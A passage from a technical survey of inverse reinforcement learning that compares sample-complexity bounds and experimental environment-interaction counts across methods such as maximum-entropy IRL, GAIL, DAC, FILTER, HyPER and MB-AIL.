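3. Reduce the weights, most of all for features on which the policy did well compared with the expert, and rescale them to add up to 1.
4. After T rounds, return a policy that picks one of the T computed policies at random at the start and follows it from then on.

The resulting policy performs at most ε worse than the expert under the true reward, and it can perform much better. The number of rounds grows with ln k, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k ln k.

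Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in another driving simulator, with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored other cars, colliding 1.1 times per second. Abbeel and Ng's method produced a policy with the same collision rate, while the game method's policy drove equally fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A second demonstrator drove slowly and tried to crash, colliding 2.23 times per second. The game method's policy drove at medium speed with no collisions.

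The learner also drove at medium speed without collisions when it had no demonstrations, because the signs of the features and the transition probabilities were enough to find a sensible policy. So in this simulator, much of the improvement over the bad driver came from what the designer already knew, not from the recordings.

### The bounds on a small grid

For a concrete comparison, take a grid of 25 states with four actions and one feature per state. The reward is 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 0.9, so no policy can earn more than 10. The learner may fall short of the expert by ε = 1, with a 5% risk of doing worse. Abbeel and Ng's formula becomes

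m ≥ (50/0.1²) · ln(50/0.05) ≈ 34,539 recordings.

Syed and Schapire's formula, (2/(ε′(1 − γ))²) · ln(2k/δ), gives 12,434, where ε′ is a third of ε if the planning is exact. It has no factor of k in front because the weights add up to 1, so the bound depends on the largest error in any one feature's total, not the combined error in all of them. Syed and Schapire believed that this part of their analysis also applied to the older method, and *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used the tighter bound for both.

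Even 12,434 recordings are more than necessary. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,382 recordings are enough to estimate all 25 of the expert's totals to within 0.5. A learner whose own totals are within 0.5 of those estimates loses at most 1 in value.

Syed and Schapire also sketch what happens when the transitions are unknown. The learner estimates them from the expert's recordings and keeps the estimates only for state-action pairs that the expert visited often. In its model, every other action leads to a "dead state", so it has no reason to try anything unfamiliar. The extra error is proportional to ε if the number of recordings is on the order of

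(S³A/(8ε³)) · ln(S³A/(δε)) + SA · ln(2SA/δ).

The table applies the three formulas, with ε = 1, to the small grid and to a grid with 10,000 states. The last row leaves out an unknown constant factor.

| Bound on the number of recordings | 25 states | 10,000 states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abbeel and Ng, known transitions | 34,539 | 26 million |
| Syed and Schapire, known transitions | 12,434 | 23,200 |
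| Syed and Schapire, unknown transitions | 110,000 | 16 trillion |

These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that a learner without the transitions needs trillions of recordings. But the guarantees grow at different rates. Syed and Schapire's bound, which assumes known transitions, only about doubles for the larger grid, because the number of features appears only inside the logarithm.

### Choosing among many explanations

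Usually many policies have the same feature totals, and many rewards make the same policy optimal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts the criticism that margin-based methods assume the expert is clearly better than every alternative under a single reward. These methods face a further difficulty if the expert makes mistakes, because such a reward may not exist.

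Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the most random distribution over paths that still matches the expert's feature totals. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a path is then proportional to exp(total reward of the path). Two paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path worth one point more is 2.7 times as likely. To find the weights, the algorithm repeats four steps:

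1. Work backwards from the end of the horizon, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the paths that start with each action.
2. Divide each action's sum by the sum for its state to get the probability of taking that action.
3. Work forwards from the start to compute how often the learner would visit each state.
4. Compare the learner's feature totals with the expert's and adjust the weights, as in maximum causal entropy IRL.

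The first and third steps use the transition probabilities directly. At the solution, the learner's feature totals match the expert's, so the learner does as well as the expert under any weights. Ziebart and colleagues don't give a number of demonstrations, but they note that, by Hoeffding's inequality, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. In the small grid, doubling the features from 25 to 50 would raise the number of recordings needed from 1,382 to 1,521.

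Their experiment used the road network around Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them. They collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers. After discarding short, circular and noisy trips, they trained on about 1,850 trips and tested on 7,403. Given the start and destination of each test trip, the method's most likely route covered 78.8% of the distance actually driven, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route by expected travel time and 75.3% for a margin-based method. The improvement is modest, but the learner worked at this scale without having to drive the roads to discover the transitions, because the map already contained them.

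Transitions on roads are deterministic, which suits this method. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that can treat lucky outcomes as intended. Suppose a safe action always earns 1, while a gamble has a 1% chance of earning 10 and otherwise earns nothing. The approximation gives the gamble a weight of 0.01 · e¹⁰ + 0.99 ≈ 221 and the safe action a weight of e ≈ 2.7. It therefore predicts that the expert will gamble 99% of the time, though the gamble earns only 0.1 on average. Maximum causal entropy IRL averages over outcomes before taking the exponential, and predicts 29%. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer described this later version as the most popular formulation of IRL.

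### What the full table costs

A complete table of transition probabilities has S²A entries, one for every combination of state, action and next state. That is 2,500 entries for 25 states and four actions, and 400 million for 10,000 states. Most entries in the larger table are usually zero. On a 100-by-100 grid where an action can lead to at most five cells, 200,000 entries are enough. A full table for Pittsburgh would have at least 90 billion entries for each action, but the road map replaces it with a list of 900,000 entries.

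Continuous control tasks have no finite table of transition probabilities. Each HalfCheetah observation contains 17 numbers, and dividing each number's range into only ten intervals would give 10¹⁷ states. A designer can supply equations of motion instead, but value iteration can't update infinitely many states one by one, so the learner has to plan with approximations.

The learner needs the transitions only once, but it has to plan again for every candidate reward. On the 25-state grid, Syed and Schapire's bound requires about 13,000 rounds. With 70 sweeps of value iteration per round, that is 2.3 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. For 10,000 states, the bound is 37,000 rounds. At ten billion multiplications a second, planning would take 29 hours with the full transition table and under a minute with only its 200,000 nonzero entries. In practice, 30 rounds were enough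 to learn Abbeel and Ng's driving styles.

When the transition probabilities are known, an algorithm can use computation in place of interactions with the environment, which is worthwhile when the environment is small or sparse. Obtaining the probabilities is harder. Estimating every entry by trial would again require the number of samples that Komanduru and Honorio calculated, so later methods try to use fewer.

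### Learning rewards and transitions together

An expert's recordings contain some information about actions the expert never took. If a hiker who is in a hurry walks around a forest, the path through it is probably slow. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, turn this idea into an algorithm. They choose the reward and the transition probabilities that together make the recordings most likely. For each recorded step, the likelihood is

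(chance that the expert takes this action) × (chance that the action leads to the recorded next state).

The first factor, the probability of the expert's actions, depends on the transitions as well as the reward, because the expert chooses actions by where it expects them to lead. The second, the probability of the observed transitions, can be estimated by counting. The algorithm starts from these counts, computes the policy that the current estimates imply, and adjusts all the estimates to raise the likelihood. Herman and colleagues also allow the expert's beliefs about the transitions to differ from the real ones.

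One test of estimating the reward and transition probabilities jointly used grids made from satellite images, where a move succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% in forest. The comparison methods first estimated the transitions from the same demonstrations and then looked for a reward. Joint estimation needed far fewer demonstrations to predict the expert well, and its transition estimates were more accurate. Its reward and transition estimates also worked better on a second map.

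This result is promising, but the set-up made the problem easier. Nine sets of probabilities covered the whole map, one for each direction in each kind of terrain and one for staying put. A single step east through the forest therefore gave information about every forest cell. The experiment also assumed that the expert knew the true transitions.

Without such structure, joint estimation can't always separate preferences from transitions. Suppose the expert in the noisy two-state problem always takes the same action, which leads to each state about half the time. The expert may prefer state 2 and avoid the other action because it leads to state 2 less often, or the same may be true of state 1. Both explanations fit the recordings equally well, however many there are.

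The method also has to plan repeatedly. Each pass through its gradient calculation takes on the order of (SA)² operations per parameter. With four actions, that is 10,000 operations for 25 states and 1.6 billion for 10,000 states. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) continues this line of work by inferring the reward together with the expert's internal model of the environment. The analyst sets in advance how accurate that model is likely to be, which rules out explanations in which the expert badly misunderstands the environment.

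### Using logged data cautiously

Often there are records of an environment from someone other than the expert, such as hospital records or logs from an older robot. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, learn the transitions from such logs and the reward from the expert's recordings, without any new interactions. Their algorithm has two stages:

1. Train several neural networks on the logs to predict the next state, and measure how uncertain their predictions are.
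2. Search for a reward inside this learned model, subtracting a penalty wherever the predictions are uncertain. Each round improves the policy once and then adjusts the reward once, so there is no full planning run per reward.

The penalty prevents the learner from exploiting errors in its own model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form as r(s, a) − λu(s, a), where u is the uncertainty and λ is its weight. If λ = 2, an unfamiliar shortcut with a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4 has a penalized reward of 2. A familiar route with a reward of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.5 has a penalized reward of 4, so the learner takes it.

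Zeng and colleagues prove that the logs need to cover only the states and actions that the expert visits. For finite problems, the number of logged transitions grows with

(state-action pairs the expert visits) × (states the expert visits)/ε²,

apart from a logarithm. If the expert visited everything, the product on top would be S²A, the size of the full table. On a 100-by-100 grid, an expert who always walks the same shortest route between opposite corners visits 199 states and takes one action in each. The product falls from 400 million to about 40,000.

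The saving comes with a weaker guarantee, because the recovered reward explains the expert's choices only within the cautious model, where the penalty makes unfamiliar actions look bad. In the earlier two-room example, the recordings didn't show whether the action the expert avoided led to room B. A large enough penalty on that action would make the expert look optimal even under a reward that strongly favours room B. A learner that later used this reward with better knowledge of the transitions might go straight to room B.

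Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three MuJoCo tasks, using 5,000 expert demonstrations and logs of varying quality. On HalfCheetah, it scored 11,231 when the logs included expert data, close to the expert's 12,175. With logs from a mediocre policy, it scored 7,641, while behavioural cloning scored 4,472. On Hopper with mediocre logs, it scored 2,453, the lowest of the four methods tested, while cloning scored 2,801. The results therefore depended heavily on the quality of the logs. None of these runs used new interactions, but another policy had to take the logged steps first.

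*BiCQL-ML* (2025) removes the learned transition model as well. It estimates Q values directly from a fixed dataset and lowers the values of actions that the dataset doesn't cover. It then adjusts the reward to make the expert's actions likely. This avoids errors from simulating long sequences in an imperfect model, but the learner still has little evidence about the actions whose values it lowers.

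### When the supplied transitions are wrong

Learned transitions are never exact, and even a carefully built simulator differs from the real environment. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, calculate how much this can matter for maximum causal entropy IRL. They compare a learner whose demonstrations come from a different environment with one whose demonstrations come from its own. The difference in value is at most

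γ · (largest absolute reward) · d/(1 − γ)²,

where d measures how far apart the two environments are. For each state and action, add up the absolute differences between the two sets of next-state probabilities; d is the largest of these sums.

The formula gives the accuracy a simulator needs. With rewards of at most 1, keeping the loss below a tenth of the highest possible value requires d ≤ 0.011 when γ = 0.9 and d ≤ 0.001 when γ = 0.99. If the designer estimates the probabilities by counting, the second case needs about 120 times as many trials under the 1/ε² rule, because the error must be eleven times smaller.

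An example from Viano and colleagues shows how the loss arises. From the start state, one action leads to a good state worth 1 per step and the other to a bad state worth −1 per step, and the agent stays in whichever state it reaches. The first action fails 10% of the time in the expert's environment, leading to the bad state, but never fails in the learner's. The expert always tries to reach the good state but ends up in the bad one in 10% of its recordings. A learner that matches those visits has to choose the bad state 10% of the time. With γ = 0.9, it earns 7.2 instead of 9, and this loss of 1.8 is exactly what the paper derives.

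To fix this, Viano and colleagues train the learner against an opponent who sometimes takes control and makes the worst available move. In this example, an opponent who acts 10% of the time accounts for all the visits to the bad state. The learner's own policy can then always choose the good state, and the loss disappears.

In tests on several grid worlds that varied the randomness of the expert's environment, the standard method did worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust one stayed close to the best achievable value. With little mismatch, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse because it was too cautious. The designer also has to choose how often the opponent acts, which requires a rough idea of how wrong the transitions are.

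### Board games and text

In some domains, the transitions follow from the rules, so nobody has to estimate them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) lists board games and text generation as examples, and robotics, locomotion and video games such as StarCraft as domains where the transitions are unknown. When a language model writes, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), so the next state is the old text with that token added.

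A learner can have the transition rule and still be unable to build a table to plan with. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so no computer can go through them all the way value iteration goes through the states of a grid. GAIL still needed millions of steps in MuJoCo, even though the simulator contains the exact rules, because GAIL treated it as a black box. Having the rules lets a learner avoid trials in the real world and start from any state, but it may still have to sample a great many simulated steps.

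Text does allow one shortcut. In the maximum-entropy model with an inverse temperature of 1, no discounting and deterministic transitions, the logarithm of the expert's action probability is

ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The right-hand side is the true reward plus a potential-shaping term, so a learner that has copied the expert's token probabilities can compute a usable reward from them without generating any text. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves a closely related result, that supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning for language models, is equivalent to optimising a simplified form of the IRL objective IQ-Learn. The paper then uses the resulting token-level reward to improve the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning.

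Shaping is also less dangerous with text than in robotics, because adding a token to a text always has the same effect. In the two-state problem, a shaped reward failed after someone reversed the controls. However, the shortcut depends on how well the learner has copied the expert, and a model's probabilities may be poor guides to reward in texts unlike any the expert wrote.

Other recent methods learn a separate reward for the steps of a model's reasoning. *rePIRL* (2026) recovers one from expert solutions without labels for individual tokens, since producing those labels would take a lot of human work or a search that uses a lot of compute. A developer can combine such a reward with others in later training, which isn't possible with a copied policy alone. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a reward to separate the expert's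 reasoning from the model's own, then trains the model to score well on it. The reward can also rank candidate answers when the model is in use. This method brings back the usual loop, because the model has to write new text as its policy changes. Each token it writes is an environment interaction, even though the transitions were known from the start.

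## How far better training methods reduce environment interactions

A learner that has to practise may need less practice than GAIL does. Comparing training methods can therefore test whether the inner loop is the main reason GAIL needs so many steps. If the reinforcement learning inside IRL wastes most of GAIL's 25 million steps, a better inner loop should need far fewer with the same number of demonstrations. If the learner needs most of those steps, for instance to find out how its body moves, changing the training method should save little.

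### Keeping old data

GAIL discards each batch of 50,000 steps after one policy update. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (DAC) instead keeps every step in a replay buffer. After each episode, it updates the classifier and the policy as many times as the episode had steps, using a small random sample from the buffer each time. Over a million steps, GAIL updates its policy 20 times, while DAC updates its policy a million times.

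Reusing old data causes two problems. First, the classifier has changed since the learner took those steps, so any stored rewards would be out of date. DAC therefore recalculates each step's reward when it draws the step from the buffer. Second, the classifier should compare the expert with the current policy, but the buffer mixes the behaviour of all the earlier policies. In principle, each stored step needs a weight that reflects how likely the current policy is to produce it. These weights are hard to estimate, and DAC worked well without them.

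With four demonstrations per task and ten runs of each experiment, DAC reduced the number of interactions by an average factor of ten. After a million steps, it outperformed GAIL on every MuJoCo task tested. Both methods used the same demonstrations, so a lack of information about the expert can't explain why GAIL needs more steps.

Apart from reusing data, DAC also corrects a flaw in GAIL's reward. GAIL commonly uses the reward −ln(1 − D), where D is the classifier's probability that a step came from the expert. This reward is never negative, so it rewards the learner for prolonging the episode. Suppose the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends, while a learner goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The best classifier gives 0.5 for the step from state 1 to state 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. With γ = 0.99,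 the learner's route earns 2.44 and the expert's only 1.78. DAC avoids this by also learning a reward for the state after the end of an episode. On tasks in which a simulated arm had to reach or push blocks, the uncorrected reward failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, and more practice wouldn't have helped because the reward favoured the wrong behaviour. DAC learned these tasks quickly.

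In *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baghi and Dudek (2021) applied the same idea to a method that keeps its reward. Their learner had to walk through a crowd without bothering anyone. They used recordings of pedestrians on a university campus, which gave positions but not actions. In simulation, they replaced one pedestrian at a time with the learner.

An older method for this task, det-MEDIRL, runs new episodes every time it updates the reward, to measure how the current policy behaves. Baghi and Dudek's ReplayIRL uses old episodes from the replay buffer instead, so updating the reward requires no new interactions. After about 100,000 interactions, ReplayIRL matched the pedestrians' average features as closely as it ever would, while det-MEDIRL had only begun to converge at 10 million. At 0.04 seconds per step, that is 67 minutes of simulated walking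 for ReplayIRL and more than four and a half days for det-MEDIRL. ReplayIRL also reached its goal without a collision more often than det-MEDIRL in crowds it hadn't trained on.

Baghi and Dudek used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), in both methods. SAC itself reuses old data, so the hundredfold difference must come from how the two methods update the reward. ReplayIRL updated it every three steps, or about 43,000 times in a run of 130,000 steps. Updating the reward many times therefore requires many interactions only if the method collects fresh episodes for each update. However, the two methods also use different update formulas, and Baghi and Dudek tested them on only one kind of task.

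### Fitting a local model on a real robot

The formula in ReplayIRL is a variant of one from *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), which describes a method for real robots. To update a maximum-entropy reward, the learner needs Z, the sum of exp(reward) over all possible paths. A robot arm has too many possible paths to list, so the method estimates Z from a sample. It divides exp(reward) for each sampled path by the probability of sampling that path, then averages the results.

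For example, suppose there are three paths, with exp(reward) equal to 1, 2 and 7, so that Z = 10. If the learner samples them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a single sample gives an estimate of 2, 6.7 or 35. These estimates average 10, but the learner needs many samples to get close. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 instead, every sample gives exactly 10, so one is enough. A policy that already does well under the current reward produces samples like these. Guided cost learning therefore improves the policy and the reward together instead of training a policy from scratch for each new reward.

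To improve the policy from few attempts, the method fits a simple model of how the arm moves near its recent attempts. The model would be wrong elsewhere, but the learner stays close to those attempts. The learner starts with a controller that roughly follows the average demonstration.

The robot learned to place a dish in a rack and to pour almonds into a cup. People demonstrated each task 25 to 30 times by moving the arm by hand. Placing the dish took 90 samples, and pouring took 75 for one cup position and 130 for another. Each sample is a whole attempt, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with GAIL's step counts. If an attempt lasted 100 control steps, 90 attempts would be 9,000 steps.

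Most of the saving probably comes from starting so close to the solution, since an older IRL method with the same kind of starting controller also used few attempts, 100 for the dish and 150 for each cup position. A small number of attempts is useful only if the robot succeeds. Guided cost learning with a simpler reward, a weighted sum of features, didn't find a successful pouring behaviour in 120 attempts.

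### Starting where the expert has been

In the tree with a million leaves, a learner spends nearly all its time on branches that the expert never entered. Swamy and colleagues avoid this by starting the learner in states from the demonstrations. Their first algorithm, Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP), learns a separate policy for each step of the episode and works backwards:

1. Start in states where the expert took its final action, and try actions at random.
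2. Choose the policy for that step whose results the reward player finds hardest to tell from the expert's.
3. Go back one step, try actions in the expert's states there, and follow the policies already learned until the end.
4. Continue until the first step has a policy too.

In the 20-step tree, the learner compares only two actions at each stage. Trying each action takes one step at the last stage, two steps at the stage before it, and so on, for a total of 420 steps. Searching the leaves took 10.5 million steps on average.

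An episode of 1,000 steps would need 1,000 policies. The second algorithm, No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM), therefore learns a single policy for the whole episode. It picks a random step, starts in a state the expert was in at that step, takes a random action and then follows its current policy. It improves the policy using the results of all rounds so far.

For both algorithms, Swamy and colleagues prove that the number of interactions per round is at most on the order of

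H³A²/ε²,

times a logarithm that depends on how many policies and rewards are under consideration. Here ε is the training error, H the number of steps and A the number of actions. This number grows far more slowly with H than the A^H of standard IRL.

However, the resulting policy may fall short of the expert by as much as εH². Suppose a learner has a 10% chance of making a mistake at the first of 1,000 steps, after which it loses one point per step. It loses about 100 points per episode on average. But training starts from points throughout the episode, and only the first of the 1,000 starting points reveals the mistake. The average training error, which is also divided by the episode's length, is therefore just 0.0001. Standard IRL always starts at the beginning, so the mistake would show up in 10% of its episodes, and its shortfall grows only in proportion to H.

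Together, the two results give a very weak guarantee for the tree. Guaranteeing a result within half a point of the expert requires an ε of 0.5/H². With two actions and H rounds, MMDP's bound is then 16H⁸, ignoring constants and the logarithm. That is 410 billion steps for the 20-step tree, where 420 are enough and even blind search takes only 10.5 million. The bound falls below the number of steps blind search takes only once episodes reach a length between 40 and 50 steps. The proof shows that expert resets remove the exponential growth, but it doesn't predict how many steps a real task takes.

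FILTER, the version that Swamy and colleagues tested, starts each episode in one of the expert's states with probability α and at the beginning otherwise. Its shortfall is at most the smaller of the guarantees for these two kinds of start, though each guarantee depends on its own training error, and the mixture may not reduce both errors equally well.

The experiments compared FILTER with an improved form of GAIL that already used a more efficient reinforcement learning algorithm. Three of the five tasks were locomotion in the simulator PyBullet, with 25 demonstrations each. Behavioural cloning would normally match the expert with that many demonstrations, so the environment sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one. The other two tasks were large versions of AntMaze without these random actions. Over ten runs, FILTER found good policies significantly faster than the improved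 GAIL on four of the five tasks.

FILTER works only if the learner can restart in states the expert visited. Many simulators allow this, but Wu and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to backflip, which nobody can start in mid-air. A step in FILTER is therefore more powerful than a step in GAIL, because the learner has some of the freedom to choose its state that simulator queries provide.

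### Training on the expert's data

A learner that can't restart in the expert's states can still train on the expert's data from those states. HyPE, a method by Ren and colleagues, trains the learner on equal amounts of the expert's data and its own. The expert's data includes examples of success that the learner might otherwise need millions of steps to find. The learner's target is also easier than in standard IRL. Ren and colleagues proved a bound that only requires it to do as well as the expert on average, not to find the best policy for each reward.

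A second method, HyPER, fits a model of the environment to the same mixture and trains a policy inside that model. Because the model is software, the learner can restart it in any of the expert's states. The learner uses the real environment to collect data for the model and to test the policy.

On four MuJoCo tasks with 64 demonstrations and occasional random actions, HyPE and HyPER got close to the expert much sooner than the other methods. Their advantage was larger on harder tasks. Each method that didn't learn a model, including FILTER and the improved GAIL, had a budget of a million steps. HyPER, which does learn one, had 150,000.

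With only five demonstrations instead of 64, HyPE was still faster than the other methods without a model, but HyPER did rather poorly. Ren and colleagues suspect that five demonstrations are too few to fit an accurate model. HyPER's low interaction count therefore depends partly on having more demonstrations. If each demonstration lasted 1,000 steps, 64 of them gave the learner 64,000 steps of data about the environment that it didn't have to collect itself.

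In the large AntMaze, FILTER and the other earlier interactive methods scored zero. HyPE did better but beat behavioural cloning only when expert resets were added. HyPER also beat cloning, without any resets in the real environment. It reached cloning's score with about a tenth of the interactions that HyPE with resets needed, though it had first trained its model on 80,000 recorded steps. FILTER did well in Swamy and colleagues' own maze experiments, but there it had expert data in its training mix as well as resets, and in the large AntMaze neither alone was enough to beat cloning.

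### Assuming the worst about unfamiliar actions

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of expert data more directly. They added the expert's steps to the replay buffer of a standard IRL method and counted the steps it needed to reach 90% of the expert's score. With 16 demonstrations, it needed 0.7, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8 million steps on four MuJoCo tasks. That was about 10% fewer than the earlier count without expert data on the second task and at least 30% fewer on each of the others, a useful reduction but much smaller than DAC's tenfold one.

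Expert data alone doesn't stop the learner from trying all the other paths, so Wu and colleagues replace the inner loop with offline reinforcement learning, a family of algorithms for learning from fixed records. Like BiCQL-ML, these algorithms are pessimistic, meaning that they give low values to actions that the records don't cover. In the tree, the demonstrations never include going right, so a pessimistic learner gives that action a low value and never explores those branches. It still plays some episodes of its own to learn how to recover from mistakes.

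The table gives the number of training rounds before the learner stayed at 90% of the expert's score for five consecutive rounds. The first row is SAC with expert data in its buffer, and the other rows are four pessimistic algorithms.

| Inner loop | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC with expert data | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
| CQL | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
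| IQL | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
| AWAC | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

CQL and AWAC were faster than SAC on every task, although AWAC's advantage on Hopper is well within the margin of error. The other two methods were slower than SAC on HalfCheetah. The reduction from 597 rounds to 6 on Walker2d is the most impressive result, but each number is an average of only three or four runs.

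A larger problem with these savings is that the learners may have succeeded early without learning much from practice. They had about 64 demonstrations and no random actions. Cloning can match the expert under those conditions, which is why Ren and colleagues added noise to their own tests, and a pessimistic learner that stays near the demonstrations behaves much like a clone. Two other tests are more convincing. When the environment replaced 1% of actions on HalfCheetah with random ones, the CQL version reached 107% of the expert's score and cloning reached 78%. In the small AntMaze where cloning had reached 74%, the CQL version reached 97%.

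### The lowest counts

MB-AIL, the method in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used the fewest environment interactions on these tasks. Like HyPER, it learns a model of the environment. It plans with whichever model predicts the most reward, choosing among all those that fit its data almost as well as the best one. If the prediction is wrong, data from the next episode reveals the error and improves the model.

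With 64 demonstrations, MB-AIL needed about 60,000 steps on Hopper, 120,000 on Walker2d and 90,000 on Humanoid. Its final scores were 96%, 90% and 99% of the expert's. The table compares these step counts with the earlier ones but leaves out the real robot and the crowd, which are different kinds of task.

| Task and method | Demonstrations | Interactions | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One MuJoCo task, GAIL with TRPO | 4 | 25 million | *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* |
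| Same task, GAIL with PPO | 4 | 10 million | *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* |
| Four MuJoCo tasks, SAC with expert data | 16 | 0.7 to 1.5 million | Wu and colleagues |
| Four noisy MuJoCo tasks, HyPE | 64 | 1 million (budget) | Ren and colleagues |
| Same noisy tasks, HyPER | 64 | 150,000 (budget) | Ren and colleagues |
| Hopper, MB-AIL | 64 | 60,000 | *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees* |
| Walker2d, MB-AIL | 64 | 120,000 | *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees* |
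| Humanoid, MB-AIL | 64 | 90,000 | *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees* |

The number of environment interactions falls about 400-fold from the first row to the Hopper result, but the number of demonstrations rises from 4 to 64. If each demonstration has 1,000 steps, the expert provided more steps on Hopper than the learner took. The demonstrations alone weren't enough, since cloning reached only 79% of the expert's score on Hopper, 58% on Walker2d and 6% on Humanoid. Ren and colleagues hold that cloning can match the expert with 64 demonstrations, so the results also depend heavily on implementation details.

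Even so, the MB-AIL results limit how many of GAIL's environment steps we can attribute to unknown transition probabilities. MB-AIL isn't given these probabilities either, yet on Hopper it nearly matched the expert after 60,000 steps with 64 demonstrations. A learner with only four demonstrations might need more steps, but it's hard to see why it would need 25 million to learn how the same robot moves.

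Other recent work tries to reduce the number of demonstrations. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) uses one demonstration for each of eight simulated tasks and ten for a ninth. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one recording of the expert's states, without the actions, for tasks such as Cartpole, Mountain Car and Hopper. Running MB-AIL with a single demonstration would show how much its low number of environment interactions depends on having 64 demonstrations.

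For comparison, *FlashSAC* (2026), which introduces an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm for robots, gives nearly every method a million steps on MuJoCo and PPO four million. These learners receive the true reward but no demonstrations. A million steps is therefore a normal amount of practice on these tasks, with or without IRL, although the budgets don't show when each learner became good.

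### Which savings are specific to IRL

Some of the savings come from improvements that help any reinforcement learner. For example, GAIL needed fewer interactions after switching to PPO, which didn't change how it learns about the expert. Replay buffers and learned models are also standard in ordinary reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between how fast a pessimistic algorithm learned from fixed records with a known reward and how fast it worked inside IRL, which suggests that progress in one carries over to the other.

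ReplayIRL's hundredfold saving is the clearest example of a saving specific to IRL, because ReplayIRL and the method it was compared with both used SAC and differed only in the reward update. DAC's saving comes partly from a more efficient reinforcement learning algorithm and partly from training the classifier on old data and correcting the reward. The improved GAIL that Ren and colleagues tested did far better than ordinary GAIL on Humanoid within a million steps, but it also combined a new reinforcement learning algorithm with three changes to the classifier's training.

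Expert resets and expert data are harder to classify. Both rely on demonstrations, which every IRL method has, but a learner that knows the true reward could use demonstrations in the same way. FILTER and HyPE both adapt techniques from ordinary reinforcement learning.

An experiment could separate these effects by using the same task, demonstrations and target, such as 90% of the expert's score, in every run. It would have to count every environment step, including those used to train the classifier. The first four runs would combine an old or a new reinforcement learning algorithm with a known or an unknown reward. If the new algorithm cut the count from 10 million to 1 million with a known reward, and from 25 million to 2.5 million with an unknown one, both counts would fall tenfold and the whole reduction would be general. If the count with an unknown reward fell to 500,000 instead, a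 further factor of five would be specific to IRL.

A fifth run would add demonstrations to the learner that is given the true reward, either by resetting it to demonstrated states or by including them in its training data. If the number of interactions it needs falls by the same factor as the IRL learner's, demonstrations reduce exploration whether or not the reward is known. A sixth run would train a learner from scratch on the final reward that IRL recovered, keeping that reward fixed. If this takes 100,000 steps and the original IRL run took 150,000, learning the reward during training accounts for a third of the original run's interactions.

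## Whether recovering a reward is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning

Theory allows a cleaner comparison than these experiments would, because a theorem can fix the number of states S, the number of actions A, the horizon H and the accuracy ε, and change only what the learner has to find. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner sees the reward as it plays and has to find a policy within ε of the best one. If the transition probabilities can differ from stage to stage, this takes on the order of

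H³SA · log(1/δ)/ε²

episodes in the worst case, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. For 25 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, H³SA is 800,000.

In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) point out that finding one feasible reward takes no samples, since a reward of zero always qualifies. Much of the theory therefore aims to estimate the whole set of feasible rewards, which is far harder.

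### The distance between two reward sets

To say that an estimated set is within ε of the true one, Metelli and colleagues need a distance between sets. They first define the distance between two rewards as the largest difference between them in any state, action and stage. The Hausdorff distance between two sets then takes three steps:

1. For each reward in the true set, find the nearest reward in the estimated set, and note the largest of these distances.
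2. Do the same from the estimated set to the true set.
3. Take the larger of the two numbers.

Step 1 detects rewards that the estimate misses, and step 2 detects rewards that it wrongly includes. Suppose a reward depends on a single number θ, and the true set runs from 0 to 1. If the estimate runs from 0 to 0.9, the distance is 0.1. If the estimate contains only θ = 0, every reward in it is correct, but the distance is 1 because the true reward θ = 1 is that far from the only reward in the estimate.

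A tiny error in the transition probabilities can also put the estimated set of rewards far from the true one. In the noisy two-state problem, the two actions reach state 2 with probabilities 0.501 and 0.500, and a learner that gets their order wrong estimates the set r1 ≥ r2 instead of r2 ≥ r1. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the closest point in the estimated set to the true reward (−1, 1) is (0, 0), at distance 1. The distance would still be 1 if the two probabilities differed by a billionth.

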